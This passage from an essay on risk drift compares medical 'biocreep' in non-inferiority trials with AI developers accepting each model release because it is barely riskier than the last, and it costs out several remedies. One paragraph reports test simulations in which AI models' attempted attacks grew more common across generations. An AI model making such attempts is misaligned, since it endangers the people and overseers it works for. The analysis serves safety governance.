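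The device's record was no help either, because none of the operators the researchers met could recall it preventing an accident. An earlier Paris tram had a control lever modelled on one from the Lyon metro, where drivers hardly needed it because the trains had an automatic pilot. Tram drivers used theirs all day, and some developed disorders of the hands, wrists, arms and shoulders. A developer that reuses an approved safeguard in a new AI product could make the same mistake.

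### How drift works in medicine

Medical researchers call the downward slide "biocreep". *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials.

The usual margins leave plenty of room for this. Companies typically aim to show that a new drug preserves at least half of the existing drug's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. In an invented example, drug A cures 40 more patients in every hundred than a placebo does:

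| Drug | Smallest effect allowed if compared with the previous drug | Smallest effect allowed if compared with drug A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 20 |
| D | 5 | 20 |

Drug D could pass its trial with an eighth of the original effect. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention, therefore recommends basing margins at least partly on the trials that compared the original drug with a placebo. It describes the risk as real in that field, because several approved drugs of the same class have similar but not identical effects.

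Medical devices can drift in the same way. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that researchers comparing stents or heart valves from different manufacturers often allowed relative margins above 1.5, so the new device could cause over 1.5 times as many bad outcomes. If 4% of patients have complications with the first stent, a margin of 1.5 allows 6% with the second, 9% with the third and 13.5% with the fourth. The review also warns against accepting a loss for a benefit that exists only in theory. For example, manufacturers designed dissolving stents so that patients could stop taking anti-clotting drugs sooner and would have fewer late clots, but such expected benefits may not exist. An AI developer that accepts a slightly less safe model because it should be better in other ways also needs evidence of those benefits.

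Sloppy trials make drift more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* simulates four successive trials, each of which compares a new treatment only with the one before. Each new treatment is less effective than the last by a tenth of the original treatment's effectiveness, so the fourth is 40% worse than the original. The nominal chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment is 2.5% per trial. If a tenth of the patients switch to the other treatment but the researchers still count them in their original group, that chance can rise to between 8% and 10%, because the two groups look more alike.

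Four wrong acceptances in a row would still be rare. If the trials are independent, the probability is about 1 in 2.6 million when each trial has a 2.5% chance of a wrong acceptance, and 1 in 10,000 when each has a 10% chance. Most of the danger probably comes from the margin itself, since a treatment slightly worse than the last one can pass without any error by the researchers.

The same dilution can affect a trial of two AI models. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, sends some queries to an older model. Suppose a new model fails 1.2% of tasks and the old one fails 1%, so the new one is worse by the full 0.2-point margin. If the old model handles a tenth of the new one's tasks, the new model will seem worse by only 0.18 points. With 30,600 tasks for each model, the chance of wrongly passing the new one rises from 5% to about 8%. The developer could avoid this by recording which model did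 each task.

It is harder to establish whether biocreep has made treatments worse in practice. The study that describes the half-effect rule examined registered and published trials, and its title states the conclusion that the choice of margins doesn't protect against degradation on average. This shows that the usual protection is weak, but patients may not be getting worse drugs than their parents did, because companies also develop better ones and many new drugs still have to beat a placebo.

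American law allows similar chains of comparisons for medical devices. Under the 510(k) route, which covers most medium-risk devices, a manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, which may itself have qualified by comparison. Most AI medical devices on the American market have taken this route. So did DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip that DePuy recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. The case shows that a device can pass its comparison and still be unacceptable, though one case can't show how often such chains fail.

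### Drift in frontier AI

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, warn that using existing AI models as the baseline could easily lead to "exponential growth in risk". They are most worried about open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be too dangerous, so each release raises the baseline permanently. If a company withdraws a closed model, the baseline can return to where it was. They describe judging each open-weight release against the last as a "slippery slope".

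Risk grows exponentially only if the allowed increase is a share of the latest model's risk. If each open-weight model may instead add half a percentage point to a novice's 1% chance of making a biological weapon, the growth is linear, and eight releases raise the chance to 5%. This is still a concern because neither rule sets an upper limit. But Raman and colleagues' warning is an argument about incentives, and they do not measure whether risk has already risen.

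They recommend measuring how much a model helps people beyond what those people could do without AI, and accept that comparison with other models can be useful as long as it isn't the only one. For open-weight models, they suggest a limit well below expert level, perhaps halfway between novice and expert. If novices score 20% on a test of dangerous skills and experts score 80%, that limit is 50%. If three successive open-weight models scored 45%, 49% and 53%, the third would exceed the limit even though it scored only four points higher than the second.

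Drift can be sudden as well as gradual. Williams and colleagues call the gradual pattern a "boiling frog" and the sudden one a "race to the bottom". In the first, several companies each make a small cut in safeguards, and every cut seems reasonable by itself. In the second, one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow. For example, five companies might each have safeguards that stop 90 of every 100 attacks. If one lets its safeguards weaken until they stop only 50, and the other four match it, successful attacks per 100 rise from 10 to 50 in a single step. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the laxer company would help only a little if OpenAI could meet it by stopping 51.

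The gradual pattern is harder to notice, and nobody is clearly responsible for tracking the total risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' safety frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and often don't explain how to combine risks, even for a single model. Williams and colleagues think both patterns are plausible unless a regulator or some other body can step in.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that the conditions for drift exist, but not that drift has occurred. Several companies have clauses that let them weaken safeguards in response to a competitor, and Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. These changes make it easier to accept more risk, but they don't show how much more, if any, the companies have accepted.

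Test results also don't show whether repeated comparison has shifted the accepted level of risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash's slightly worse safety score reflects only one change from one model to the next. The UK AI Security Institute's simulations are more useful because they put several generations through the same test. Attempted attacks became more common over three OpenAI models, while Anthropic's rate rose and then fell to zero. But three models make a short series. Even a real increase would not show that repeated comparison had caused it, because neither company released its models on the grounds that they were no worse than their predecessors on this test.

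To detect drift in the accepted level of risk, researchers would have to run the same tests, under the same settings, on every major model since a fixed date, and check the results against incidents in real use. They would also need to know why the company accepted each model. If every model had passed because its risk was close enough to the previous model's, and risk had still risen overall, that would be strong evidence that repeated comparison had caused the drift.

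### What each remedy costs

The coding agent can be used to compare the remedies. It starts at 4 destructive actions per 10,000 tasks and has 14 successors, each of which may be up to 5% worse than its reference. The numbers in the table are the highest rates that each rule would allow:

| Rule | Highest rate per 10,000 tasks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous release | 7.9 | None beyond the comparison itself |
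| Compare with the original release | 4.2 | Keeping and retesting an ageing model |
| Allow a total increase of 15% | 4.6 | Full assessments of trivial changes |
| Use only fully assessed models as references | 4.6 | More full assessments |
| Withdraw references that fail | 7.9 | Reassessing every model that relied on them |
| Review every fifth release against a limit of 5 | 6.1 | Estimating absolute risk |

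The third row assumes that the developer never gets permission to exceed the 15%. The fourth assumes that every fifth release is fully assessed and may be 5% worse than the last fully assessed model.

Comparing every new model with the original gives the lowest ceiling on accepted risk. Medical researchers use a similar approach when they test how far they can shorten a course of treatment. If they shorten it step by step and compare each length only with the last, they risk biocreep, in which small losses of effectiveness add up. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this by testing all the lengths in one trial. An AI developer could likewise run the original model alongside each new one whenever the tests change. At $10 a run, 30,600 extra runs would cost $306,000 each time. The developer would also have to keep the original model in working order, and the comparison would become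 less informative as new models took on work that the original could never do.

This remedy also doesn't protect improvements. If the agent's rate falls to 2, a later version can go straight back up to 4.2. PTIL/PSA, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, makes a related criticism of fixed acceptance criteria. It says they generally don't encourage companies to reduce risk further, and that a weak criterion is the right choice from a business perspective. Comparing each release with both the original and its predecessor would help. The agent would then need 16 releases to return from 2 to 4.2, giving the developer or a regulator time to notice.

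A cumulative budget counts small changes together, as rail's additionality criterion does, and suits products with many updates. Harmless updates pass quickly, but eventually a trivial change will use up the rest of the budget and trigger a full assessment. Developers and the regulator may also disagree about when the count resets.

Measurement errors also add up. With 30,600 tests on each model, a comparison has an uncertainty of about ±0.16 percentage points. The uncertainty of a total grows with the square root of the number of independent comparisons, so adding up nine gives about ±0.47 points. Comparing the ninth release directly with the original keeps the uncertainty at about ±0.16 points. The budget is therefore more reliable if the developer occasionally measures the total change directly.

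Banning references that were themselves accepted only by comparison breaks the chain at a different point, and the EU's Code of Practice apparently contains such a ban. Medical researchers insist on a well-established standard of comparison for a similar reason. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains that showing a new treatment matches an old one is informative only if there is good evidence for the old one. Showing that two experimental treatments are equally effective adds little, because both may be useless.

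The ban adds little expense for a small model launched alongside a fully assessed large one. It adds more for a long line of minor updates, because each update is less similar to the last fully assessed model, and the developer eventually has to pay for another full assessment. The ban also depends on those assessments being strict. If assessors accept each new model because it is only slightly riskier than the last one they assessed, the accepted level of risk still drifts upward, but in fewer, larger steps.

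Withdrawing failed references doesn't lower the ceiling in this example, because slow drift may never produce an incident that discredits a particular reference. Withdrawal is still useful after sudden discoveries, such as a hidden fault that several later models may share. But if ten models rely on one reference, withdrawing it means ten new assessments at once. This gives a developer a strong reason to play down evidence against a reference that supports most of its products. The EU's Code allows six months for the new assessments, which reduces the disruption, but the dependent models can usually stay on sale in the meantime.

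In a periodic absolute review, a reviewer judges whether the current risk is acceptable, regardless of how it reached that level. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals for safety cases in which the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold for a limited period of deployment. When that period ends, the developer would have to make the argument again with newer evidence. Periodic absolute review is the only one of the five remedies that can deal with ratcheting in both directions, because a reviewer can also relax a requirement whose burden far outweighs the harm it prevents.

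A fixed limit is difficult to apply because reviewers need an estimate of absolute risk, which developers use comparison to avoid. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds and for more testing whenever the range of plausible estimates includes the limit. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Risk can also rise between reviews. In the table, it passes a review at 5 and then climbs to 6.1 before the next one. To keep it at 5 or below, reviewers would have to set the limit at about 4.1 or review every release.

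For closed models, it seems best to compare each release with the same original reference and occasionally review its absolute risk. The fixed reference slows drift in the accepted level of risk between reviews, and the reviews catch what an ageing reference misses. Open-weight models need an absolute review before release, because the developer could not withdraw the model if a later review found that the risk had become unacceptable.
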